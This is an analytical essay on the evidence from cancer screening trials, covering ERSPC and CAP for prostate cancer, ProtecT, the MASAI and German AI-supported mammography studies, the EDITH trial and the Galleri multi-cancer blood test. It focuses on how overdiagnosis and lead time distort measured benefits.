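The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in Belgium and the Netherlands in 1993 and spread to eight countries. Its main analysis covers about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 at entry. It excludes France, where fewer than half of the invited men came for a test. The screening group had 72,888 men and the control group, which was not invited, had 89,348, according to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*. The groups differ in size because Finland assigned three men to the control group for every two it invited.

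*A 16-yr Follow-up of the European Randomized study of Screening* (Hugosson, Roobol and colleagues, 2019) reports that most centres invited men every four years and recommended a biopsy if the PSA level was 3.0 ng/ml or more. Doctors at first took six tissue samples and later 10 to 12. Of the invited men, 83% came at least once, and 28% of those had at least one positive result. About 24% of the biopsies found cancer. The other 76% followed false positives, so any overdiagnosis was among the 24%. The ASCO Post, however, cites the 24% figure itself as a sign of overdiagnosis.

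The main outcome was death from prostate cancer. A committee decided each man's cause of death from medical records without knowing which group he had been in, so that a known screening result could not sway its judgement. Analysts kept every man in the group he was assigned to, even if he ignored all his invitations.

Keeping these men in the screening group dilutes the effect of the test, but leaving them out would cause a worse error. In *Prostate Cancer Mortality in Men not Attending a Population-based Screening Program*, Leenen, Mulder and colleagues (2026) found that 1.4% of the invited men who never attended had died of prostate cancer within 20 years, compared with 1.2% of the control group, although the trial screened neither group. Among men who attended at least once, the figure was 1.0%. The attenders' death rate was 23% below the control group's and 45% below the never-attenders',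 so part of the 45% must reflect who chooses to attend. Hisashige's 45% figure for neuroblastoma screening came from the same kind of comparison, but with no randomised control group to check it against.

### The same programme at 9 and at 23 years

The investigators published their first results in 2009, after a median follow-up of nine years. Doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 8.2% of the screening group and 4.8% of the control group. The death rate from prostate cancer was 20% lower in the screening group (95% confidence interval 2% to 35%). Screening averted one death for every 1,410 men invited, or one for every 48 extra diagnoses.

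The number of invitations per death averted then fell as follow-up lengthened. *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening* gives 1,055 at 11 years and 781 at 13. Hugosson and colleagues reported 570 at 16 years, with 18 extra diagnoses per death averted. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) puts the 16-year figure at 628 (419 to 1,481), also with 18 extra diagnoses, and reports 456 invitations and 12 extra diagnoses at 23 years.

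The early figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because the reports at 9 and 11 years did not cut off every man's record after the same length of follow-up, and men who enrolled early contributed extra years. Hugosson and colleagues recalculated the results with a fixed cutoff. The table combines their figures with those of Roobol and colleagues for year 23. The 23-year surplus of cancers comes from a physician's commentary, Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*.

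| Years of follow-up | Extra cancers per 1,000 men invited | Deaths averted per 1,000 men invited | Men invited per death averted (95% interval) | Extra diagnoses per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39 | 0.5 | 1,947 (963 to infinity) | 76 |
| 13 | 35 | 1.4 | 742 (478 to 1,650) | 26 |
| 16 | 31 | 1.8 | 570 (380 to 1,137) | 18 |
| 23 | 27 | 2.2 | 456 (306 to 943) | 12 |

At year 9, the programme appeared to produce 76 extra diagnoses for each death averted, but the interval reached infinity, so the programme might have averted none. By year 23, the estimate had fallen to 12 (8 to 26). It fell mainly because the number of deaths averted rose more than fourfold, while the number of extra diagnoses shrank by just under a third.

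Vickers and Lilja, in *Time for another rethink on prostate cancer screening*, warned in 2012 against treating the ratio of diagnoses to deaths averted as a fixed property of the test. Shortly after screening begins, the ratio is infinite, because screening adds diagnoses at once but the deaths it averts would have occurred years later. They criticised the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, for concluding with "moderate or high certainty" from interim data that PSA testing had no net benefit.

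Hugosson and colleagues suggest why the benefit was slow to appear. Many men whose cancer was found at their first test already had incurable disease, and they died in the early years despite screening. Also, at the trial's 16-year follow-up, half of the diagnosed men in the screening group had been followed for less than 8.8 years since their diagnosis, which is short for a disease that often grows slowly.

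Roobol told Erasmus MC that the effect of screening "increases over time". This is true of the absolute number of deaths averted, but the relative reduction fell from 20% at 16 years to 13% at 23 (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). The same happened at the trial's Gothenburg centre, where men had a test every two years. The reduction there was 44% at 14 years and 29% at 22, according to *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening* and *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer*, while the number of invitations per death averted fell from 293 to 217. The relative reduction probably shrank because invitations stopped. Cancers that arose afterwards could kill men in both groups, which moves the ratio of the death rates towards one without undoing the benefit already gained.

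Early data can also raise hopes too far. Hanley (2010) re-analysed the nine-year results and forecast that the reduction in deaths would reach 50 to 60% if screening went on for several years and follow-up lasted until the effect was fully visible. The reduction measured at 23 years was much smaller, at 13%. That figure averages over years before and after screening had its greatest effect and includes men who never attended, so it is not a direct test of the forecast. But it shows how much a forecast from nine years of data can differ from the reduction a health service eventually gets.

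### How to estimate overdiagnosis from excess incidence

The surplus of cancers in the table is not a count of overdiagnosed men. Some of those cancers would have caused symptoms later, and the control group had not yet caught up. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*, set out the excess-incidence method for the simplest case, a single round of screening:

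1. Randomly assign people to a screened group and a control group, and screen the first group once.
2. Record the share of the screened group in whom the test finds cancer. Call it S.
3. Keep counting diagnoses in both groups. Let A(t) be the share of the screened group diagnosed by year t, including at the screen, and B(t) the share of the control group.
4. Calculate the excess as a share of the screen-detected cancers, E(t) = (A(t) − B(t)) / S.
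5. Wait until E(t) stops falling. What remains is the estimate of overdiagnosis.

E(t) falls because screening has already found cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later, in year 4 or year 9, say. For a time, the screened group therefore has fewer new diagnoses than the control group. Brentnall and colleagues call this the compensatory drop.

A little algebra shows why stopping early overstates the problem. Let q be the share of screen-detected cancers that would never have surfaced, and let L be the lead time of the others. If the groups are otherwise alike, then

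E(t) = q + (1 − q) × P(L > t).

The last term is the share of cancers that would have surfaced but have not yet. It cannot be negative, so E(t) is always at least q, and equals q only once the longest lead time has passed. If 10% of the cancers are overdiagnosed and the lead times of the rest are spread evenly over 15 years, the method gives 70% at year 5, 40% at year 10 and the correct 10% at year 15.

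Real data show a similar pattern. Brentnall and colleagues used CAP, a British trial that invited about 189,000 men for a single PSA test and found cancer in 1.19% of them. The invited group had more diagnoses than the control group, and this excess equalled about 80% of the screen-detected cancers at 5 years and 40% at 10. By 15 years doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 7.08% of the invited group and 6.94% of the control group, so the excess had fallen to 11.7% of the screen-detected cancers (0 to 26.7%). It may fall further, since some lead times could exceed 15 years.

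Each round of screening restarts the process. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* modelled 20 years of mammograms, assuming that they only made diagnoses earlier and overdiagnosed nobody. The screened women still had 37% more diagnoses than unscreened women at year 20, and 15% more at year 30, a decade after the last mammogram. Brentnall and colleagues note that the median time since the last screen in ERSPC was only 8 years, although the trial had followed the men for 23. Diagnoses in the control group are therefore probably still catching up with those in the screened group.

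The method can also underestimate overdiagnosis. If men in the control group get PSA tests from their own doctors, some of them will be overdiagnosed too, and subtracting their diagnoses lowers the estimate for the screened group. In CAP, an estimated 10 to 15% of the control group had such a test within ten years. Brentnall and colleagues calculate that the 11.7% would rise to 20.1% under an extreme assumption about this testing. Leenen and colleagues cite estimates of 7 to 37% for testing outside the trial in the early years of ERSPC, depending on the centre and the definition.

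The CAP excess of 11.7% excludes the effect of deaths from other causes. When Brentnall and colleagues added English death rates, the estimated chance that a screen-detected cancer would not otherwise have come to light within 15 years was 16% for a man of 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. These estimates quantify the earlier argument that P(H|Y,x), the chance that a detected disease is dangerous, falls as patients get older. Brentnall and colleagues assumed the same lead times at every age, so the whole increase comes from older men being more likely to die of something else first. If lead times are shorter in younger men, as some analyses suggest, the difference between ages would be larger.

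### What treating screen-detected tumours achieved

Screening prevents deaths only if doctors can help the men it identifies. The British ProtecT trial tested this. *Fünfzehn-Jahres Ergebnisse nach Monitoring, Operation oder Strahlentherapie aufgrund eines Prostatakarzinoms* (Spohn and Grosu, 2024) reports that PSA testing found localised prostate cancer in 2,664 men, and that the investigators randomly assigned 1,643 of them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring.

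*Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* describes monitoring as a PSA test every three months for the first year and every six or twelve months after that. A 50% rise in PSA within a year, or any other concern, could lead doctors to re-examine the cancer and offer treatment. ProtecT therefore compared immediate treatment with monitoring followed by treatment if the cancer seemed to progress. It had no group that doctors would leave untreated whatever happened.

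*From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median of 15 years:

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to distant parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in deaths (p = 0.53). In every group, about 97% of the men had not died of prostate cancer. Treatment halved the number of men whose cancer spread. But *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that surgery harmed sexual function and continence more than monitoring did, and that radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function more than monitoring did.

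ERSPC, where screening saved lives, made a different comparison from ProtecT, so the two results need not conflict. Most men in the ERSPC control group whose cancer was going to kill them found out about it late. Every man in ProtecT found out early, and those on monitoring could still have treatment. Both trials fit the idea that much of the benefit of screening may come from knowing about a dangerous tumour in time, and that doctors can leave many of the other tumours alone until they change. ProtecT cannot prove this, because only 45 men died of prostate cancer and the cancer spread more often in the monitored men.

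### What an early cutoff hides

With follow-up cut off at nine years, ERSPC resembled the German neuroblastoma study. Both had a large surplus of diagnoses and no clear difference in deaths. Longer follow-up showed a benefit in ERSPC but still no clear difference in the German study. Investigators could not have predicted these outcomes from the early counts. They needed to know how long the disease takes to kill, which is a few years for most fatal neuroblastomas and often more than a decade for prostate cancer.

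An early cutoff can also hide harm. After ten years of ProtecT, about 1% of the men in each group had died of prostate cancer, so anyone who counted only deaths would have concluded that monitoring added no risk. By year 15, cancer had spread in about 25 more men in the monitoring group than in either treatment group. Some of these men may later die of it, in which case the 15-year death rates were also measured too early to show the harm from monitoring.

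These trials suggest that outcome labels can mislead a classifier when follow-up is too short. If developers trained a program on biopsies from men like those in ProtecT's monitoring group, using the label "died of prostate cancer within ten years", about 1% of the men would have the label. But 3.1% died of the disease within 15 years, so roughly two thirds of the tumours that had killed by then would be labelled harmless. The errors would be concentrated among the lethal tumours that take longest to kill, and the program would learn to treat the features of those tumours as signs of low risk. A later cutoff would reduce the error but require older data.

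### How doctors read the 23-year result

After 23 years, 1.4% of the men in the screening group had died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the control group. Nick James, a professor of prostate cancer research quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, considers the benefit comparable to that of breast or bowel screening. He thinks the trial probably underestimates the benefit, because some men in the control group also had PSA tests. A review of 13 trials with more than 790,000 men, published in November 2026, also supports repeated screening. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a systematic review and meta-analysis looking at PSA-based screening*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan says that testing every two to four years between the ages of 55 and 69 may reduce deaths, but that a single invitation does not appear to offer meaningful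 benefit.

The Sensible Medicine commentary takes the same percentages as a reason to decline the test. It points out that 499 of every 500 men invited get no benefit, and that overall mortality was identical in the two groups, with 49% of the men dying of other causes. It concludes from the identical mortality that detecting prostate cancer does not prolong life, which goes further than the data allow. With about half the men dead in each group, chance alone can shift the difference in overall deaths by about half a percentage point either way, more than twice the 0.22 points by which screening reduced prostate cancer deaths. Overall mortality could therefore well be the same even if the benefit is real. The point about the 499 men is sound, since the benefit is small compared with the other risks of death for a man in his seventies or eighties.

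Derek Rosario, a urologist who advises the UK's screening committee, estimates from this result that if Britain had started screening about 20 years ago, some 10,400 men a year would now die of prostate cancer instead of 12,000. This would require diagnosing and treating about 18,000 men. He calls this clear evidence of benefit, though perhaps a smaller benefit than doctors had anticipated. The word "treating" makes the harm look greater than it need be. Vickers and Lilja made the same objection when the Task Force used the 2009 figure of 48, because some of the diagnosed men were under surveillance.

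In November 2026 the American Cancer Society (2026) endorsed regular PSA screening. Its new guideline recommends a test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk, and earlier testing for men at high risk, according to Scripps News' *American Cancer Society changes prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026). For almost 30 years the society had advised men to discuss the benefits and harms with a clinician first. The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026) warns that many people will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations.

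### An answer about an older practice

In ERSPC, men with a raised PSA level went straight to biopsy. Many doctors now order an MRI scan first and do a biopsy only if the scan looks suspicious. Brentnall and colleagues report that in randomised trials such additional tests have reduced the detection of low-grade cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Treatment has changed too. Doctors in the United States offered surveillance to fewer than 10% of men with low-risk disease around 2010, according to Vickers and Lilja. In England and Wales in 2021, only about 8% of men with low-risk cancer had radical treatment.

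Ben Lamb, another urologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, describes this as a paradox of long-term studies: practice has already changed by the time the data arrive. Supporters of screening expect the changes to improve the balance of benefit and harm, since fewer men now have needless biopsies or operations. But the benefit may also have shrunk. An oncologist commenting on the Sensible Medicine article argues that better drugs for advanced cancer reduce the need to find cancer early. MRI could also miss some of the tumours whose early removal saved lives in ERSPC. Rosario says no outcome data yet show that MRI-based screening can match the trial's reduction in deaths.

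The Gothenburg 2 trial is testing MRI in about 37,000 men, and the charity Prostate Cancer UK has put £42 million into TRANSFORM, a trial of modern screening methods due to start in 2026. ERSPC published its first mortality result 16 years after it began, and at that pace TRANSFORM would publish its own in about 2042.

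## AI-supported mammography: more cancers found, and what that shows

A screening trial that counts deaths can take decades, but one that counts interval cancers can report within a few years. Swedish investigators counted interval cancers in Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. They enrolled the first woman in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026. Radiologists who worked with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with almost no change in false positives. But interval cancers fell only slightly, so most of the extra cancers were probably not ones that would have surfaced within two years.

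### How the AI divided the work

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The MASAI investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four screening sites either to this double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described the procedure in 2023, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*:

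1. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program marks suspicious spots. The radiologist reads the image first without the marks and then with them.
4. Radiologists recall women whose scores are in the top 1%, unless the finding is an obvious false positive.

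In earlier studies, 87 to 90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, which suggested that one reader might be enough for the other examinations.

Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. They labelled more than 10,000 cancers using biopsy results and also marked tumours that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. Training on these overlooked tumours should help the program find cancers sooner. However, a biopsy does not show which cancers would have caused harm.

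MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. AI-supported reading would pass if the results ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The investigators took into account the expected saving in radiologists' time when they chose this margin.

### Results in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 report was a safety check on the first 80,000 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

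*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added two years of follow-up. The table's counts of women and of all cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An invasive cancer has grown into the surrounding tissue, whereas an in situ cancer is still confined to where it began, usually a milk duct. Luminal A is a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type of invasive cancer.

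| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

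The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). ecancer nevertheless reports that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

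The fall in aggressive interval cancers, from 59 to 43, is the most encouraging result for patients because these tumours are the most important to catch in screening. Gommers and colleagues report the figures only descriptively. A rough calculation puts the ratio between 0.49 and 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too.

### Where the surplus lies

Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than radiologists without it, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55. They would have fallen by 1.4 if all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years. So about 1.2 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women (rough 95% interval 0.2 to 2.2) either would have surfaced more than two years later or were overdiagnosed. One round of screening can't show how many were overdiagnosed.

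The types of tumour offer a clue. Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, which was worrying because many in situ cancers never become invasive. In the full trial the share was lower. Hernström and colleagues counted 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the control group, and 68 in situ cancers against 45. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 21 were not luminal A. Combining these counts with the interval cancers gives a rough balance after two years, if we assume that pathologists typed every invasive tumour:

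| Type of cancer | Extra cancers found at screening | Change in interval cancers | Surplus after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | +23 | +3 | +26 |
| Invasive, luminal A | +32 | +2 | +34 |
| Invasive, other types | +21 | −16 | +5 |
| All | +76 | −11 | +65 |

For the more aggressive types, the fall in interval cancers nearly matches the extra detections, as we would expect if AI helped radiologists find dangerous tumours a year or two early. Almost all of the extra detections without a matching fall are in situ or luminal A cancers. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but so would long lead times, since slow tumours take longer to cause symptoms. Chance could also have shifted either of the changes in invasive interval cancers by ten or more cases.

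Two years is far too short for the number of cancers found in the control group to catch up. In the British prostate trial CAP, the excess of diagnoses was still shrinking more than ten years after the test. Breast tumours may become apparent sooner, but some luminal A tumours probably cause no symptoms for many years.

### Why sensitivity rose so easily

The rise in sensitivity from 74% to 81% was statistically significant, and it looks like direct evidence that AI-supported reading misses fewer cancers. But investigators cannot count every cancer that was present on the day of the screen. They estimate sensitivity as

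detections / (detections + interval cancers).

Sensitivity in the AI group was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had not fallen, there would have been about 93, and sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. If they had risen by 20%, the most the investigators would accept, sensitivity would have been 75%, still higher than in the control group. Sensitivity would have fallen only if interval cancers had risen by more than 29%.

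Harmless tumours can only improve this measure, because those that radiologists find count as successes, while those they miss never cause symptoms and so never count as failures.

This can badly distort the comparison, as the in situ cancers show. Radiologists with AI found about 50% more of them than radiologists without it. Yet by the usual formula, sensitivity for in situ cancer was about 91% with AI (68 of 75) and 92% without it (45 of 49). The control group presumably had about as many in situ cancers as the AI group, but the ones that radiologists missed rarely surfaced within two years, so the calculation left them out.

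Interval cancers are a better guide to benefit because most are found through symptoms, but they are still a surrogate endpoint. Finding such a tumour a year earlier helps only if treatment works better at that point, and MASAI did not measure deaths.

### Which tumours an AI reader adds

In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's score while they read, so the investigators could not tell which cancers the radiologists would have missed without it. In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's result. The AI was a version of Transpara that the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as the one in MASAI, and it was run on every mammogram. If either radiologist found a mammogram suspicious, or Transpara scored it 10, a conference of radiologists reviewed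 it and decided whether to recall the woman.

Doctors diagnosed 115 breast cancers. The two radiologists had flagged 105 of them, and the AI alone had flagged the other 10. Finding those 10 took 149 extra recalls. One was in situ, and the other nine were invasive and luminal A-like. In this study, luminal A-like meant that a cancer was sensitive to hormones, lacked the growth-promoting protein HER2, and had fewer than 20% of its cells positive for Ki-67, a marker of cell division.

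Luminal A-like tumours made up 59 of the 99 invasive cancers in the study. If the AI's nine had been drawn at random from the 99, the chance that all nine would be luminal A-like would have been less than 1%. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists flagged. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks hormone receptors and HER2.

| Invasive cancers | Found by the AI | Found by an average radiologist |
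|---|---|---|
| Luminal A-like | 53 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
| All other types | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Distorted tissue, no calcium deposits | 33 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| Density only | 29 of 35 | 28 of 35 |

The AI was about as good as an average radiologist at finding the more aggressive types. But the radiologists already found about 90% of those, so the AI could find few more. The radiologists missed about a third of the luminal A-like tumours, so most of the cancers still to be found were slow-growing.

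Lehnen and colleagues offer a visual explanation. Some tumours provoke a fibrous reaction in the surrounding tissue, which appears on a mammogram as spiculations (lines radiating from a point) or as a distortion of the breast's normal structure. Slow-growing tumours provoke this reaction more often than triple-negative ones. The AI was much better than the average radiologist at finding distortions, but only about as good at finding cancers that appeared only as a dense area. The three triple-negative tumours with the lowest AI scores all appeared only as dense areas.

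If this explanation is right, spiculation is a real example of the image feature imagined earlier, one that raises the score given by a program trained on biopsy results even though it points to a slower-growing tumour.

Lehnen and colleagues note that their results may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. They also warn that the subgroups were small and that follow-up was too short to count interval cancers. MASAI's results are somewhat reassuring, since radiologists with AI also found more cancers of the aggressive types. The two studies used the program differently, which may explain part of the contrast. In Germany the AI could only add to what two radiologists had already found, while in Sweden it replaced one reader for most examinations and guided the others.

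Some luminal A-like tumours, like some prostate cancers, grow slowly but will still kill if nobody treats them. The German radiologists could check whether a woman flagged by the AI had cancer by looking at the image again and then ordering a biopsy, but they had no comparable way to check whether the cancer would have harmed her.

### Why estimates run from 4% to more than half

A reliable figure for overdiagnosis in ordinary breast screening would give some idea of how many of MASAI's extra cancers were harmless, but published estimates range from about 4% of all screen-detected cancers to well over half of in situ cancers. They differ because researchers use different methods, count different cancers and make different assumptions about how tumours develop.

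The low figure comes from a British case-control study led by Oleg Blyuss, which Allegretto describes in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. The researchers compared the screening histories of 57,493 women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010 or 2011 with those of 105,653 women without the disease. If screening creates extra diagnoses, women who attended screening should be overrepresented among those diagnosed.

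Women who attend screening may also differ from those who don't in their underlying risk of breast cancer. Before correcting for this, Blyuss and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed. The correction reduced the figure to 3.7%, or about three women in every 1,000 who attended all their screens. The result therefore depends heavily on how well they estimated the difference in risk.

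Blyuss and colleagues think others have exaggerated overdiagnosis. They conclude that the British programme causes "at worst modest overdiagnosis", and even their uncorrected figure is lower than earlier estimates. They also argue that a woman deciding whether to attend needs the absolute risk, three in 1,000, more than the share of cancers that are overdiagnosed. Their case is reasonable for the programme they studied, which invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. They acknowledge that screening more often or at older ages could cause more overdiagnosis. Their figure also describes cancers that radiologists found before the present AI readers existed.

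Other researchers use natural-history models, which reconstruct the hidden growth of tumours from screening records. Ryser and colleagues used such a model for the estimate mentioned earlier, that about one in seven screen-detected cancers is overdiagnosed under screening every two years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting semi-Markov mixture models of cancer latency* (Morsomme, Ryser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version. A woman starts out healthy, may develop a silent but detectable tumour, and may later develop symptoms. The time between the tumour becoming detectable and causing symptoms is called the sojourn time. A fraction ψ of tumours are indolent and never cause symptoms, so their sojourn time is infinite. The remaining 1 − ψ have sojourn times drawn from a probability distribution. If a detectable tumour is present, each screen finds it with probability β.

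Nobody observes when a tumour begins or whether it is indolent. The model therefore considers all the hidden histories that could have produced each woman's record of negative screens, positive screens and interval cancers. It then estimates which values of ψ, β and the sojourn times make the whole set of records most plausible. If p is the chance that a particular detected tumour is indolent, the chance of overdiagnosis is

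p + (1 − p) × P(death from another cause before symptoms).

Length bias makes p larger than ψ. Suppose 100 tumours arise each year in a population, five of them indolent, and the other 95 cause no symptoms for four years on average. After 20 years without screening, and ignoring deaths, there would be about 100 indolent and 380 progressive tumours undetected. If a first screen found them all, 21% would be indolent, although only 5% of new tumours are. A second screen two years later would find about 10 indolent and 150 progressive tumours, so the indolent share would drop to 6%. An estimate of this share based on first screens can therefore be much higher than one based on a long-running programme.

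With only ten years of follow-up, such models cannot distinguish a tumour that would take 40 years to cause symptoms from one that never would. This affects the estimated share of indolent tumours more than the total estimate of overdiagnosis, because most women would die of something else within those 40 years.

The widest disagreement concerns in situ cancers. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) simulated the lives of the same virtual Dutch women with and without screening every two years. They divided the number of extra diagnoses under screening by all diagnoses under screening, and estimated that 20% of in situ cancers were overdiagnosed. Across different definitions of overdiagnosis, their estimates ranged from 18% to 94%.

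Much of this range comes from the choice of which cancers to count in the unscreened women. Without screening, doctors often discover an in situ cancer only after it has become invasive. Poelhekken and colleagues counted those invasive cancers as diagnoses that would have happened anyway. Leaving them out made the unscreened women appear to have far fewer diagnoses and raised the estimate to 56%. Counting only cancers found by screening raised it to 74%. They recommend including the invasive cancers, since a tumour that would have become invasive and been diagnosed later was not overdiagnosed.

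Five American models used the same definition but produced estimates from 34% to 72%, partly because the modellers made different assumptions about how tumours develop. If every invasive cancer begins in situ, roughly 61 to 91% of in situ cancers must progress, but if invasive cancers can also arise directly, the figure is only about 20 to 25%. Doctors treat almost every in situ cancer they find, so researchers have had little chance to see which assumption is correct, though trials of monitoring low-grade cases are now under way.

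In these simulations, grade (how abnormal the cells look) does not separate harmless cases from consequential ones very well. Poelhekken and colleagues estimated overdiagnosis at 24% for grade 1, 20% for grade 2 and 18% for grade 3. An earlier model gave 60%, 56% and 45%. The small differences may partly reflect missing data, because Poelhekken and colleagues had to assume that 5% of in situ cancers regress whatever their grade.

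If 4% of MASAI's 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, three women would be affected, and if half were, 38 would be. But these percentages are averages over all the cancers in a group, and the extra cancers that AI helps to find may not be average. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were luminal A-like, compared with 50 of the 90 that radiologists flagged. So even if we knew exactly how much overdiagnosis occurs under ordinary screening, we could not work out from that how much AI adds.

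### What EDITH will measure

In November 2026 Britain began a much larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the number of women to be invited at nearly 700,000. According to its entry in a trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the investigators plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and to assign whole clinic days at random to one of three procedures:

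- two human experts read each mammogram, as now;
- one expert reads it first, and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed;
- the AI reads it first, and its score determines whether one expert or two will read it.

The main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The investigators will regard one extra cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, a threshold they chose to match the difference in MASAI's 2023 report. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. An AI could meet both targets by finding only harmless tumours, as long as biopsies confirmed they were cancer.

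Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, is aware of this risk. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that the researchers want to avoid overdiagnosing milder disease. However, the registry entry lists neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer as an outcome. The leaflet for women, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (University of Warwick, 2026), includes unnecessary recalls, anxiety and radiation among the risks of taking part, but not overdiagnosis.

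Leaving out deaths is understandable. The New Statesman reports that Britain screens more than two million women a year for breast cancer, preventing about 1,300 deaths. At that rate, screening the 220,000 women in one arm of EDITH would prevent about 140 deaths. Even if AI increased the benefit by a fifth, it would prevent fewer than 30 additional deaths, spread over many years. A trial of this size probably could not distinguish that difference from chance.

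The secondary outcomes are more informative. The investigators will record the size, type and grade of the cancers, count interval cancers for three years, and compare how many cancers are found in each group at the next screen. Each group will be about four times the size of a MASAI group, which should roughly halve the uncertainty about interval cancers. EDITH could show whether the fall in aggressive interval cancers in Sweden was real.

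The next screen, three years later, will be harder to interpret. The AI groups should have fewer cancers left to find if AI brings diagnoses forward, but detecting harmless tumours could produce the same result. Suppose AI finds 100 harmless tumours in one group, while radiologists miss 100 similar tumours in the control group and then find 60 of them at the next screen. The AI group has 60 fewer cancers in that round, just as it would if AI had found 60 cancers early. Yet none of the 100 tumours AI found would ever have caused symptoms, and ordinary screening has also overdiagnosed 60 women in the control group. To tell the difference, researchers would need an unscreened comparison group, which EDITH does not have.

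The first analysis will take place before the count of interval cancers is complete. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so the three-year count cannot finish before late 2031.

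## A blood test whose signal no human can read

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, screens for more than 50 types of cancer. Doctors cannot read its signal themselves, the way a radiologist can look again at a mammogram that an AI program has flagged. In 2026 Galleri became the first test of its kind with results from a randomised trial. Screening found four times as many cancers in people who had the test as in people who did not, but doctors diagnosed late-stage cancer about equally often in both groups.

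### How Galleri works

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and in a person with cancer, some may come from the tumour. DNA carries small chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control which genes are active. Their pattern, known as methylation, differs between tissues and between healthy and cancerous cells. A laboratory reads the pattern on the fragments in a blood sample, and a classifier labels the sample "cancer signal detected" or "no cancer signal detected". If it detects a signal, it also predicts where in the body the cancer began, so that doctors know where to look.

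GRAIL trained the classifier on blood from people with and without diagnosed cancer. The labels were therefore diagnoses, which did not distinguish harmless cancers from harmful ones.

Galleri is a superhuman classifier in the sense used here, because no expert can look at the methylation data and judge whether the person has cancer. Doctors have to check a positive result with scans and biopsies. Finding a tumour confirms the result, but GRAIL (2026) warns in its safety information that when doctors cannot confirm a cancer, either there is none or their tests were insufficient to find it. In the trial, 1,801 people had a positive result and doctors diagnosed cancer in 937 of them. The other 864 count as false positives, though a few may have had tumours that nobody could find.

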